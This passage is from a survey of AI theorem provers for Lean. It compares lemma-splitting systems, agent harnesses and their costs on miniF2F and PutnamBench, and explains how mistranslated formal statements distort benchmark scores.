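| Medium | Revises the main proof in the same way, and also runs a light search on each difficult lemma that it fails to prove | 331 of 657 |
| Heavy | Tries to prove or disprove thousands of conjectures about the problem, then runs a medium search with the most useful ones | Not tried |

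The team used the medium budget only on problems that the light budget had not solved. The 331 solved problems therefore include the 201 solved with the light budget, and the extra depth added 130. Medium-budget proofs can exceed 1,000 lines, far longer than any earlier prover could reliably write in one piece.

The heavy budget is meant for problems where the model cannot find an approach on which to base a plan. The search instead begins with about 5,000 guesses about properties that might hold. For an equation with an unknown function, one guess might be that the function never takes the same value twice, and another that it is periodic. After days of searching, the store contains several thousand proved facts.

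A scoring program discards facts that are irrelevant or have very short proofs, and passes a few hundred of the rest to the final search. It favours lemmas that the model rarely proved, because these often turned out to be crucial. With this method, Seed-Prover proved Problems 3 and 4 of the 2025 IMO during the competition and Problem 1 after the deadline. It had proved Problem 5 with the medium budget, and a separate geometry program solved Problem 2.

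Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of the problems in each half of miniF2F, validation and test, with the medium budget. With the heavy budget, it also solved the last validation problem but not the last test problem. The paper does not compare lemma-style proofs with ordinary ones after the same training, so it is hard to say how much of the score comes from the format.

### A planner and a prover

Hilbert, from Apple and the University of California San Diego, divides the work between existing models. General-purpose models can plan well but make many mistakes in long Lean proofs, as Gemini's 49.1% on miniF2F suggests. Specialized provers write good short proofs but are worse at planning and at using error messages. Hilbert has four parts:

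| Part | Task | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | Writes plans and sketches, judges lemmas and fixes errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Prover | Writes short formal proofs | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters |
| Verifier | Checks statements, sketches and proofs | Lean |
| Retriever | Finds relevant mathlib theorems by meaning | A search over descriptions of theorems |

The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If they fail, the reasoner writes a sketch, and the prover makes four attempts at each lemma in it. The reasoner then judges whether each unproved lemma is true. Trying the prover first saves money, because it is cheaper to run than the reasoner and a finished proof makes the judgement unnecessary.

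If the lemma seems true, the reasoner tries to prove it using theorems from the retriever, with up to six corrections per attempt. It abandons a failing proof longer than 30 lines, on the assumption that the lemma needs further splitting. Hilbert then repeats the whole procedure on that lemma, up to five levels deep.

Varambally and colleagues tested several versions on miniF2F:

| Version | miniF2F test |
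|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2 | 99.2% |
| The same without the retriever | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion parameters) as prover | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, as reasoner | 94.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as reasoner | 90.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, four attempts | 74.6% |

The choice of reasoner mattered more than the choice of prover. Using a much weaker prover reduced the number of problems solved by only two, while replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Flash as the reasoner reduced it by eleven. Two levels of splitting were enough to solve 98.4% of the problems, so deeper levels added little on this benchmark. The retriever mainly saved tokens. On the problems that needed splitting, the reasoner used an average of 2.3 million tokens with the retriever and 4.0 million without it.

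PutnamBench shows much more clearly how important the plan is. With one run per problem, Hilbert solved 55.9% of the 660 problems using Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 13.3%, or 88 problems, using gpt-oss-120b. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 by itself with correction, so splitting hardly helped when the planner was weaker.

The failures suggest the same cause. With gpt-oss-120b, 87% of unsuccessful runs ended while the system was still trying to produce a valid sketch. With Gemini, the largest share (45%) ended later, while the reasoner was trying to prove a lemma.

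Hilbert's best-known PutnamBench result is 462 of 660 problems, or 70.0%. That result took several runs per problem, and the team did not record how much computing they used, so the single-run figure of 55.9% is a better basis for comparison with systems on a fixed budget. The 462 proofs averaged 1,454 lines, and the longest had more than 15,000.

### Lemmas for a tree search

Splitting also helps provers that work tactic by tactic. *Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, describes such a system. A model with more than 200 billion parameters generates tactics for a Monte Carlo search similar to AlphaProof's. The model reasons in words before each output, which can contain several tactics. The search merges proof states that have the same goals and assumptions to avoid exploring them twice. It can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which exposes false lemmas.

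Aristotle runs a planning loop around this search. The system writes an informal proof, rewrites it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, translates their statements into Lean and corrects any that Lean rejects. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts for a new list, with instructions that mention that the strategy may be wrong or the steps too large.

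For the hardest problems, Harmonic also retrained the model on its own searches between attempts. The lemmas made this retraining more useful, because the model could learn from lemmas it had proved for one plan and use what it learned on another.

Like DSP, Aristotle can recover from mistakes in an informal draft. In its draft for Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO, it confused a sequence that decreases at one step with one that decreases at every step, but repaired the argument while translating it into Lean.

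Aristotle solved five of the six problems from that exam, including the geometry problem, for which it used a separate solver. *Aristotle* does not report scores on miniF2F or PutnamBench, total compute or numerical ablations. But Harmonic said the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget.

Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in the same year by writing whole proofs instead of single tactics. Harmonic noted that both systems used informal plans, lemmas and feedback from Lean. This supports the view that splitting proofs into lemmas mattered more than the choice between tactics and whole proofs, though one six-problem exam is a small test.

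### The last problems in miniF2F

Delta Prover and Seed-Prover brought miniF2F close to its ceiling in July 2025, and Hilbert followed in September:

| System | miniF2F test | Statements used | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Prover | 95.9% | Lean 4 version with errors fixed | 10 problems, including 3 of the 20 from the IMO |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | No corrected version named | IMO Shortlist 2007, A6 |
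| Hilbert | 99.2% | No corrected version named | IMO Shortlist 2007, A6, and AMC 12A 2020, Problem 25 |

The missing version information makes it hard to compare the scores exactly, especially when two systems differ by a single problem. But a false statement has no proof, so Seed-Prover's version contained at most one false statement and Hilbert's at most two. The scores can't be used to detect errors that make a problem easier than the original.

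Problem A6, which both systems failed to prove, concerns 100 non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1. The task is to show that *a*₁²*a*₂ + *a*₂²*a*₃ + … + *a*₁₀₀²*a*₁ is less than 12/25.

Some of the problems that were hardest for Seed-Prover are straightforward in ordinary mathematics. The team cites Problem 12 of the 2021 AMC 12A, among others, and attributes the difficulty to Lean, where it is awkward to count a polynomial's roots or relate them to its coefficients. For provers with high scores, miniF2F was therefore partly a test of skill with Lean's library.

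### Training a prover to use tools

Scores on PutnamBench could still improve. Five months after the first Seed-Prover, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described a version that learned during training when to call Lean. The model can send Lean one lemma at a time, search mathlib for relevant theorems and run Python programs, for example to test a guess on small numbers. The system saves each lemma Lean accepts, so the model doesn't have to write it again. A single attempt can use up to 28 tool calls and about 64,000 tokens.

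The reward was 1 for a complete proof and −1 for a failure. The team removed training problems that the starting model solved too easily or could not solve. During training, the success rate on the remaining problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, and the average length of an attempt fell from 28,000 tokens to 17,000.

This model alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems. It made eight separate runs at each problem, with up to eight attempts per run, and each new attempt in a run started with a summary of the last failure. The earlier Seed-Prover had solved 331 with its medium budget, which used far more computing.

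The full system adds two other models. One writes an informal proof, and the other, the sketch model, turns it into formal lemmas. The team trained the sketch model by reinforcement learning too, which required a way of scoring a sketch before anyone had proved its lemmas. A sketch earns a reward of 1 only if it meets three conditions:

- It contains at least three lemmas.
- Lean accepts its structure.
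- A language model gives it a score of at least 0.7 for quality, which includes whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem.

If the informal prover finds that any lemma is false, the sketch fails. These conditions are meant to rule out bad splits like those in the probability example, where one lemma was false or as hard as the theorem.

During a search, the tool-using prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch goes back for revision. If it can do neither, the lemma gets its own plan and sketch, up to four levels deep. If the search still fails, it restarts with the lemmas already proved.

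The full system solved 580 of 660 problems (87.9%), 221 more than the tool-using prover alone. It also used more computing, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the sketches. It found most of the solutions within the first few hours, but others took up to 53 hours, and the total grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used. The team tested the system on several harder benchmarks but not on miniF2F, where the system's predecessor had missed only one test problem.

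### The price of splitting

The PutnamBench results improved faster than the computing budgets grew. An H20-day here is one day on an H20, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia:

| System | Budget per problem | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, light | 64 to 256 proofs | 201 of 657 (30.6%) |
| Seed-Prover, medium | 18 H20-days | 331 of 657 (50.4%) |
| Hilbert | One run | 55.9% of 660 |
| Hilbert | Several runs, total not recorded | 462 of 660 (70.0%) |
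| Seed-Prover 1.5, tool-using prover alone | 8 runs of up to 8 attempts | 359 of 660 (54.4%) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 580 of 660 (87.9%) |

Even so, ten days on a GPU is a lot of computation for one exam problem, and a few hard problems can account for much of the total. For the PutnamBench problems that Hilbert solved, the median number of model calls was 817 and the average was 5,352. A failed search can take even more computation, because the system may keep splitting lemmas until it reaches its limits.

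A much simpler system later came close to Hilbert's single-run score. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with compiler feedback, search tools and a notebook for lessons from failed attempts, but has no separate procedure for splitting proofs. The agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run, using 4.2 million tokens per problem. The paper gives Hilbert's use as 1,880 million tokens per problem. Varambally's team reported that Hilbert used an average of 24.4 million, but counted only solved problems, so failed searches may explain much of the difference.

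The comparison suggests that a stronger model can do much of the planning without an elaborate program around it. It does not show that splitting was unnecessary for the models of 2025, because Claude Opus 4.5 is also newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. By late 2026 the cost had fallen much further. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Opus 5 produced accepted proofs of all 672 problems, at an average of $4.72 each.

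## General-purpose models working with the Lean compiler

Most of the strongest provers of 2025 relied on at least one model specially trained in Lean. By early 2026 this was no longer necessary. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose commercial model, proved 365 PutnamBench problems running in the minimal agent that Requena and colleagues built, whereas the specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 had proved 86. By autumn, other general-purpose models had proved all 672 problems.

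Developers call the program around a model an agent harness. It gives the model tools, passes back Lean's errors and enforces a budget.

### How the minimal agent works

Requena's agent, AxProverBase, works in rounds, with a limit of 50 per problem:

1. The model reads the theorem, its last attempt and its own notes. It can make one batch of searches in mathlib or on the web, and then it writes a new proof.
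2. Lean compiles the proof. If the model has left a `sorry`, the program deletes it first, so that Lean reports the goal still open at that point.
3. If the proof has no errors or gaps, a reviewer, also a language model, checks that the theorem is unchanged and that no trick got the code past the compiler. The search ends if the reviewer approves.
4. Otherwise, the model rereads the attempt and the feedback, updates its notes and starts the next round.

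The model's instructions include a made-up example, a proof that *n* + 0 = *n* for natural numbers:

| Round | Proof | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `simp`, the simplifier | The goal *n* + 0 = *n* remains |
| 2 | Induction on *n*, with `sorry` in both cases | Two open goals, 0 + 0 = 0 and *n* + 1 + 0 = *n* + 1 |
| 3 | `rfl` for the first goal, `rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]` for the second | Unknown name `Nat.add_succ` |
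| 4 | `omega`, an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic | Proof complete |

The `simp` tactic proves this theorem at once, but the example shows how the model can use an incomplete proof to find out what remains to be proved.

Requena's team measured how much each part of the agent helped on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. Without the loop, every model they tried proved only about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts. Feedback from Lean brought the largest improvement, memory the second largest, and search the smallest. Without memory, a model saw only its last attempt and tended to repeat older mistakes. With notes instead of a record of its last five attempts, the agent proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower total cost, and its results varied half as much between runs.

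The choice of model mattered much more inside the loop than outside it. Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, partly because the Gemini models kept using old versions of Lean and mathlib. Import lines name the library files a proof needs, and faulty ones caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but about 1% or less of the two Claude models' errors.

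Raising Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens per round helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less. The agent used the higher limit for its full PutnamBench run.

### Agents with fewer tool calls

Earlier agents had scored much lower. On the PutnamBench leaderboard of January 2026, GPT-5 had solved 28 problems with ten tool calls per problem, and Ax-Prover had solved 91 with about 100 tool calls. Ax-Prover, whose design influenced that of Requena's agent, also uses a general-purpose model, which can edit files, search the library and decide when to compile.

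In December 2025 the investment firm G-Research tried an even simpler approach, using commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model edit files and run commands (Patel, 2025, *The Three Horsemen*). G-Research instructed the agents to replace the `sorry` in a file with a valid proof, compile the file, and leave all definitions and other files alone. The best setup proved 213 problems.

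Additions to the basic setup made very little difference. Patel tried special tools for Lean, extra written instructions and AI-written informal proofs as hints, but Claude used the extra instructions on only about 10% of the problems. All the setups together solved 220 problems, seven more than the best single setup.

These results aren't a controlled comparison, because the models and budgets changed along with the tools. Still, ten tool calls are very few for a Putnam problem. Even the later and much more efficient Forall agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, compiled a median of seven times per accepted proof, and one proof took 56 compilations.

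### Aleph Prover's four runs

Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover had much larger budgets. It is not purely general-purpose, because the company fine-tuned it to prove properties of computer code. Requena's team found no detailed public account of its method, although Tsoukalas and colleagues originally planned to list only results with a paper describing the general method.

Logical Intelligence first ran Aleph on every problem with a soft limit of $100 each. Each later run covered only the problems that remained and had more money to spend:

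| Results published | Limit per problem | New proofs | Total solved | Average lines per new proof | Average Lean checks per new proof | Total cost of new proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | $100 | 500 | 500 of 660 | 730 | 1,841 | $11,669 |
| 22 December 2025 | $300 | 137 | 637 of 672 | 1,285 | 4,241 | $22,875 |
| 6 January 2026 | $1,000 | 31 | 668 of 672 | 1,887 | 6,569 | $10,833 |
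| 25 August 2026 | $500 more | 4 | 672 of 672 | about 5,300 | | $4,336 |

The line count and cost in the last row are the differences between the final totals and the earlier ones.

The first 500 proofs cost about $23 each, and the last four about $1,084 each. The 172 problems left after the first run accounted for 77% of the total cost. The slowest proof took 69.5 hours.

The larger budgets explain only part of the later gains. For the second run, Logical Intelligence also switched to more expensive models, and the 2025 exam added 12 problems. By the end of the third run, Logical Intelligence had corrected 27 of the statements it solved, some of which may have been unprovable before.

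### Revising the whole plan

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) splits problems into lemmas, as Hilbert and Seed-Prover 1.5 do, but it revises the whole plan at once. The plan, called a blueprint, is a Lean file of definitions and unproved lemmas, and each lemma has a list of the earlier results its proof may use. The system tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel, and each prover sees only the results on its lemma's list.

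A prover that fails has to explain why, by proving that the lemma is false, arguing that it is probably false, or suggesting smaller lemmas that would make it easier. A model then rewrites the blueprint, keeping the lemmas that already have proofs. This revision can change a bad plan that recursive splitting could spend a long time trying to prove piece by piece.

Problem A6 of 1971 asks for a proof that if *n*^*c* is an integer for every positive integer *n*, then *c* is a non-negative integer. One blueprint included the lemma that any integer-valued function *f* that never decreases and satisfies *f*(*mn*) = *f*(*m*)*f*(*n*) is a power function, *f*(*n*) = *n*^*k*. The prover disproved the lemma, using the function that is always 0 as a counterexample. The condition gives *f*(1) = *f*(1)², so *f*(1) can be 0 or 1, and the next blueprint added the assumption *f*(1) = 1. The system disproved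 at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 problems.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, the first blueprints led to proofs of 200 problems. After 16 revisions, the total was 508, at a cost of $294 for the whole benchmark. Using up to four runs and guiding the blueprints with informal proofs raised the total to 597, at a cost of $986. By July 2026, a version using Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had solved 642 problems.

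Goedel-Architect also proved all 244 miniF2F test problems, 242 of them in one run. It then used informal proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove the other two, including the Shortlist problem A6 that Seed-Prover and Hilbert had missed. Chung and colleagues believe it was the first Lean prover to solve all 244. The informal proofs seem to have been essential. Nine hard problems, including these two, had each gone unsolved in 4 to 12 runs without informal proofs, but each was solved at least once in a similar number of runs with them.

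### Full scores at lower cost

At least three other systems soon matched Aleph's full score. Lwin lists Humanfia, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and NEAR AI's agent, which uses DeepSeek V4. The third is Lwin's own Forall agent. None of the three depends on a specialized theorem-proving model.

NEAR AI's agent works in one long conversation with access to a command line, and tries again if it fails. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the hardest problems can take the agent days of repeated attempts.

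Forall runs a coding agent in a restricted workspace with tools for compiling Lean and searching the library. If the agent stops without a valid proof, the harness sends it the latest errors and tells it to continue. When a proof passes the automatic checks, a fresh session of the model reviews it without seeing how the first session found it. Of the 672 proofs found with Claude Opus 5, 662 passed their first review and the other ten passed their second. The median problem took 27 minutes and the slowest took three and a half hours, whereas Aleph had averaged more than six hours.

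| System | Solved | Mean cost per problem | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | 672 | $73.98 | Several, not disclosed |
| Humanfia | 672 | $44.50 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Goedel-Architect | 642 | $5.80 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Forall | 672 | $4.72 | Claude Opus 5 |
| NEAR AI | 672 | $0.17 | DeepSeek V4 |

At these averages, a full set of proofs cost $49,714 with Aleph, about $3,170 with Forall and about $114 with NEAR AI's agent.

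The cost of reaching lower scores had also been falling. Aleph's first run solved 76% of the benchmark in November 2025, and those proofs cost $11,669. Goedel-Architect solved the same share by mid-2026 for $294, about one-fortieth as much. The actual difference was larger, because Aleph's figure excludes spending on problems it failed to solve, while Goedel-Architect's includes it.

### What the costs include

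The averages in the table are not strictly comparable. Logical Intelligence counts everything it spent on a problem over all four runs, except for attempts made before it corrected the problem's statement. Forall's $4.72 consists of $3.52 for writing the proof and $1.20 for reviewing it, with retries included. Lwin's comparison doesn't break down the averages for the other three systems.

The choice of average alone can make a large difference. Goedel-Architect's $294 run can be described in three ways:

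- $0.44 per problem, dividing the total by all 672 problems
- $0.58 per proof, dividing the total by the 508 solved problems
- $0.21 per solved problem, leaving out the money spent on failures

When every problem is solved, the first two figures are the same. They differ most for weaker systems, where failed attempts account for more of the cost. The minimal agent's often-quoted $12.60 includes failures, but it is an average over several benchmarks, not just PutnamBench.

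Token prices complicate the comparison further. An agent sends its conversation back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, or cached. Jain's team used prices of $0.22 per million tokens of new input, $0.007 for cached input and $0.66 for output. In their tests, 93.7% of the input to NEAR AI's agent was cached. The average price of its input was therefore

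0.063 × $0.22 + 0.937 × $0.007 ≈ $0.02 per million tokens,

about one-eleventh of the price without caching. A harness that starts many short conversations gets less of this discount, even if it sends the same amount of text. An average from another provider or another month could be quite different for the same work.

Later systems may also have had an easier benchmark if they started from the statements that Logical Intelligence had corrected. None of these averages includes the cost of training the models or developing the harness. Accounting alone cannot explain a fall from $74 to $0.17, but the exact ratio means little.

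### How much comes from the model

Separating the model's contribution from the harness's requires holding one of them fixed, and *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) holds each fixed in turn. In its harness, also called h1, the model edits a single file, and Lean checks the file after every edit and returns the errors and open goals. The harness does not prescribe a plan or a division into lemmas. After a failed submission, a model call summarizes the conversation, and work continues from the current file. This repeats until the proof passes or the money runs out.

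Several groups have tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on PutnamBench with different harnesses:

| Harness | Test set | Solved | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 32 complete proofs | 200 problems | 6.5% | |
| Lean feedback and library search, 32 attempts | 200 problems | 54.5% | |
| Goedel-Architect, 1 run with 8 revisions | 200 problems | 76.0% | |
| Goedel-Architect, up to 4 runs with informal proofs | 672 problems | 88.8% | $1.47 |
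| h1, 1 run | 672 problems | 89.0% | $1.08 |
| NEAR AI's agent, with retries | 672 problems | 100% | $0.17 |

Chung's team ran the first three tests and concluded that compiler feedback and search were not enough without a blueprint. The h1 result casts doubt on this conclusion. It also comes from a simple loop, but that loop keeps working on the same proof instead of starting again up to 32 times. The simple loop in Chung's comparison was probably a weak example of its kind.

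NEAR AI's result is harder to interpret. To match NEAR AI's setup, Jain's team used a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled 0731, apparently released on 31 July. Chung's team had published its results before then, so a better model may account for some of the difference.

With h1 as the fixed harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 642 and GPT-5.5 solved 670. A stronger model clearly helps, although the budgets differed. Moalla and colleagues say GPT-5.5 solved every solvable problem, which implies that the other two statements in their version of the benchmark had no proof as written. Gemini's run cost $6.32 per problem and matched the score of Goedel-Architect's July version, which used Gemini alongside a cheaper model and cost $5.80 per problem.

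A model's performance depends partly on how well it suits the harness. In Requena's loop, Gemini 3 Flash did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5. When Moalla's team ran both models on the same 100 problems in h1, Gemini 3 Flash did better at the same cost, which they attribute to better use of tools and caching. In Requena's loop, the model must rewrite the whole proof each round, so a model that keeps writing bad import lines can waste many rounds. In h1, it can correct the line and continue.

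Moalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a strong model in a simple, efficient loop before designing an elaborate procedure. This seems right if the only goal is to solve the problems, since simple agents now solve the whole benchmark, but it is less clear if cost matters. Jain's team compared NEAR AI's agent with their own system, LEVER, using the same model and a $3 limit per problem. LEVER solved 77 of 80 hard problems at an average of $0.95, while NEAR AI's agent solved 64 at an average of $1.44.

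LEVER keeps several plans for each goal and estimates how much each would cost to finish. A plan's estimated cost is the sum of its lemmas' costs, and a goal's is the cost of its cheapest plan. Suppose one plan has two lemmas estimated at $0.10 and $0.30, and another has a single lemma estimated at $0.25. LEVER tries the second plan first. If an attempt fails and that plan's estimate rises to $0.50, LEVER switches to the first plan, which is still estimated at $0.40. LEVER also gives each lemma its own short conversation, so the model has less text to reprocess. It used less than half as many input tokens as NEAR AI's agent.

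The choice of problems may have favoured LEVER. Jain's team ranked the benchmark by how much NEAR AI's agent had spent on each problem in its published run, and drew the 80 problems from ranks 51 to 150. These problems had been expensive for NEAR AI's method, but not necessarily for others. A random sample of hard problems might show a smaller gap.

In Lwin's tests on 100 software-verification tasks, the Forall harness also had mixed effects on cost. Adding it to Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the number of solved tasks from 93 to 100 and lowered the total cost from $69 to $62. Adding it to Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5 raised the number from 96 to 100 but increased the cost from $157 to $350. The choice of coding agent made a bigger difference to the number of tasks solved. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Forall solved 100 tasks through Codex and only 70 through OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

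On easier theorems, the choice of model mainly affects the price. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same tools and one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects. Every model proved between 45 and 52. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 49 at $0.53 per solved lemma, and DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 47 at $0.04.

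## Formal statements that differ from the original problem

A score of 672 out of 672 on PutnamBench means that the Lean kernel has accepted proofs of 672 formal statements. The kernel has no access to the exam questions, so it guarantees only that each proof establishes its formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem through five stages: the English text, its Lean translation, the prover, the kernel and the published score. Checking the translation is a separate task, and the people who built and used miniF2F and PutnamBench have missed translation errors.

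Unfaithful statements can raise or lower scores. A false statement has no proof, so it lowers every system's score. A statement weaker than the original problem is usually easier to prove, so it raises scores.

### How translations go wrong

A missing hypothesis can make a true theorem false. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, includes an olympiad problem from 1991 about 997 points in the plane. Contestants have to show that the midpoints of all the pairs include at least 1,991 different points. An early Lean version introduced the points like this:

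`(points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ)`

The early version gave a pair of coordinates to each of 997 labels but allowed all the labels to have the same coordinates. In that case there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false. The corrected version adds `Function.Injective points`, which requires different labels to have different coordinates. The early version also paired each point with itself and so counted the points themselves as midpoints. With distinct points, this would have made the theorem easier to prove.

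Sometimes a hypothesis is missing because a library definition differs from the school one. One miniF2F problem is to prove that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778, assuming that the cube root of *r* plus its reciprocal equals 3. The cube root of −8 is −2 at school, but (−8)^(1/3) is 1 in mathlib, because the definition has to fit a more general one for complex numbers. For *r* = −(3 + √5)³, mathlib's value of *r*^(1/3) is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. Its reciprocal is about 0.382, so the assumption holds, but *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is negative. Adding the hypothesis `0 ≤ r` repairs the statement.

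A translation can also drop part of the task. In Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO, contestants must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. The usual Lean version includes only the inequality.

Maximum problems often lose a part in the same way. One AMC problem asks for the largest value of *amc* + *am* + *mc* + *ac* when *a*, *m* and *c* are non-negative integers that add up to 12. The goal of the Lean version is only an upper bound:

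`a * m * c + a * m + m * c + a * c ≤ 112`

A prover does not have to show that the expression reaches 112. The formal statement would still be true with 200 in place of 112.

Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem trivial, because anything follows from a contradiction. Another early CombiBench statement concerned an infinite sequence *W* whose shortest period is *N*. To express "shortest", it assumed that no smaller number is a period:

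`(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')`

The smaller numbers include 0, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumption is false. A model can therefore prove the theorem in a few lines without any combinatorics. The correct version would require `0 < N'`.

Lean's arithmetic adds some traps of its own. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems, compares the set *M* of numbers *a*² + 1 with the set *N* of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, for positive integers *a* and *b*. Since *b*² − 4*b* + 5 = (*b* − 2)² + 1, *N* consists of 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on. *M* has the same members except for 1, so it is a proper subset of *N*. The Lean version defines *N* as

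`{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}`

When *b* is 1, 2 or 3, Lean evaluates *b*² − 4*b* as 0 instead of a negative number, so *x* is 5 each time. *N* then no longer contains 1 or 2, so it becomes a proper subset of *M*, which is the reverse of the original claim.

Division of whole numbers discards the remainder. One translation of "5 is the smallest integer *n* for which 1/2 < *n*/9" reads

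`IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5`

Lean treats these as natural numbers and rounds division down, so 1/2 is 0 and *n*/9 is 0 for every *n* below 9. The smallest such *n* is therefore 9, which makes the statement false.

Division by zero gives zero. The statement `∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1` is therefore false in Lean, because 0/0 is 0, while `∀ x : ℝ, 1 / (1 / x) = x` is true even for *x* = 0. A miniF2F problem from the 1990 AIME asks for the positive solution of

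1/(*x*² − 10*x* − 29) + 1/(*x*² − 10*x* − 45) − 2/(*x*² − 10*x* − 69) = 0,

which is 13. A contestant can ignore any *x* that makes a denominator zero. In Lean, such an *x* just turns one of the fractions into 0, so a prover has to show that the remaining two don't cancel. The original Lean version saved provers this work by assuming that all three denominators are nonzero.

### The audit of miniF2F

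Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their Lean statements and corrected more than 300 of the statements. Sixteen of the original statements were unprovable, including 13 in the test half. One of the unprovable statements lacked only a pair of brackets.

miniF2F has two new versions. In miniF2F-v2s ("simplified"), the English and Lean texts match, but both may include the answer. In miniF2F-v2c ("competition"), the IMO and AMC problems are stated as they were in the exam, without the answers contestants had to find. A multiple-choice question becomes a statement that one of the five options is correct, so a system has to choose an option and prove it.

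Five provers made 32 attempts at each test problem in each version:

| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, smaller model | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The scores of all five systems fell, but their ranking stayed the same, so the faults had only been misleading about how much each system could prove.

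The overall fall hides movements in both directions. Ospanov and colleagues sorted the faulty statements into unprovable, simplified and excessively simplified. The last group contains statements whose goal differs greatly from the original. The numbers of test problems solved before and after correction (v2s) were:

| Original statement | Problems | Goedel-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
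| Unprovable | 13 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 37 → 33 | 36 → 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 42 → 36 | 37 → 27 |
| All others | 146 | 121 → 104 | 106 → 105 |
| Total | 244 | 200 → 181 | 179 → 166 |

The "all others" row is the totals minus the three groups. The groups account for nearly all of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's fall, with five problems gained and 17 lost. They account for only two of the 19 problems in Goedel-Prover-V2's net loss. Chance is unlikely to explain the other 17, given 32 attempts at each problem. The team also edited more than a hundred statements outside these groups, across both halves of the benchmark, and Goedel-Prover-V2 may have been sensitive to those changes.

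Some of the edits have more to do with Lean than with mathematics. One problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve *y* = *x*² meets the line *x* + *y* = 1. The old statement calls the points (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), assumes that they are different and lie on both the curve and the line, and asks for a proof that √((*a* − *c*)² + (*b* − *d*)²) = √10. Ospanov's team classed this as excessively simplified. Their version defines the curve and the line as sets in mathlib's Euclidean plane and uses its distance function. Many mathematicians would call these the same problem, but the new version requires more knowledge of mathlib. The lower scores on v2s therefore reflect this requirement as well as the mathematical difficulty that the old translations had removed.

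### A ceiling of 94.7%

Because 13 of the 244 test problems are unprovable in their original formal statements, the highest possible score on that version is 231, or 94.7%. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 200 problems, which is 82.0% of the test half and 86.6% of the provable problems.

The ceiling matters more for the scores near 100%. If the kernel checked the proofs properly, any system that solved more than 231 problems must have used at least some corrected statements:

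| System | Test problems solved | Minimum number of the 13 already corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delta Prover | 234 | 3 |
| Hilbert | 242 | 11 |
| Seed-Prover | 243 | 12 |
| Goedel-Architect | 244 | 13 |

The papers on Hilbert and Seed-Prover do not name a corrected version, so their scores are the best evidence that they used one. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-f's 29.2% or other early scores on the original statements. The 13 problems are worth 5.3 percentage points, more than the gap between Delta Prover's score and 100%.

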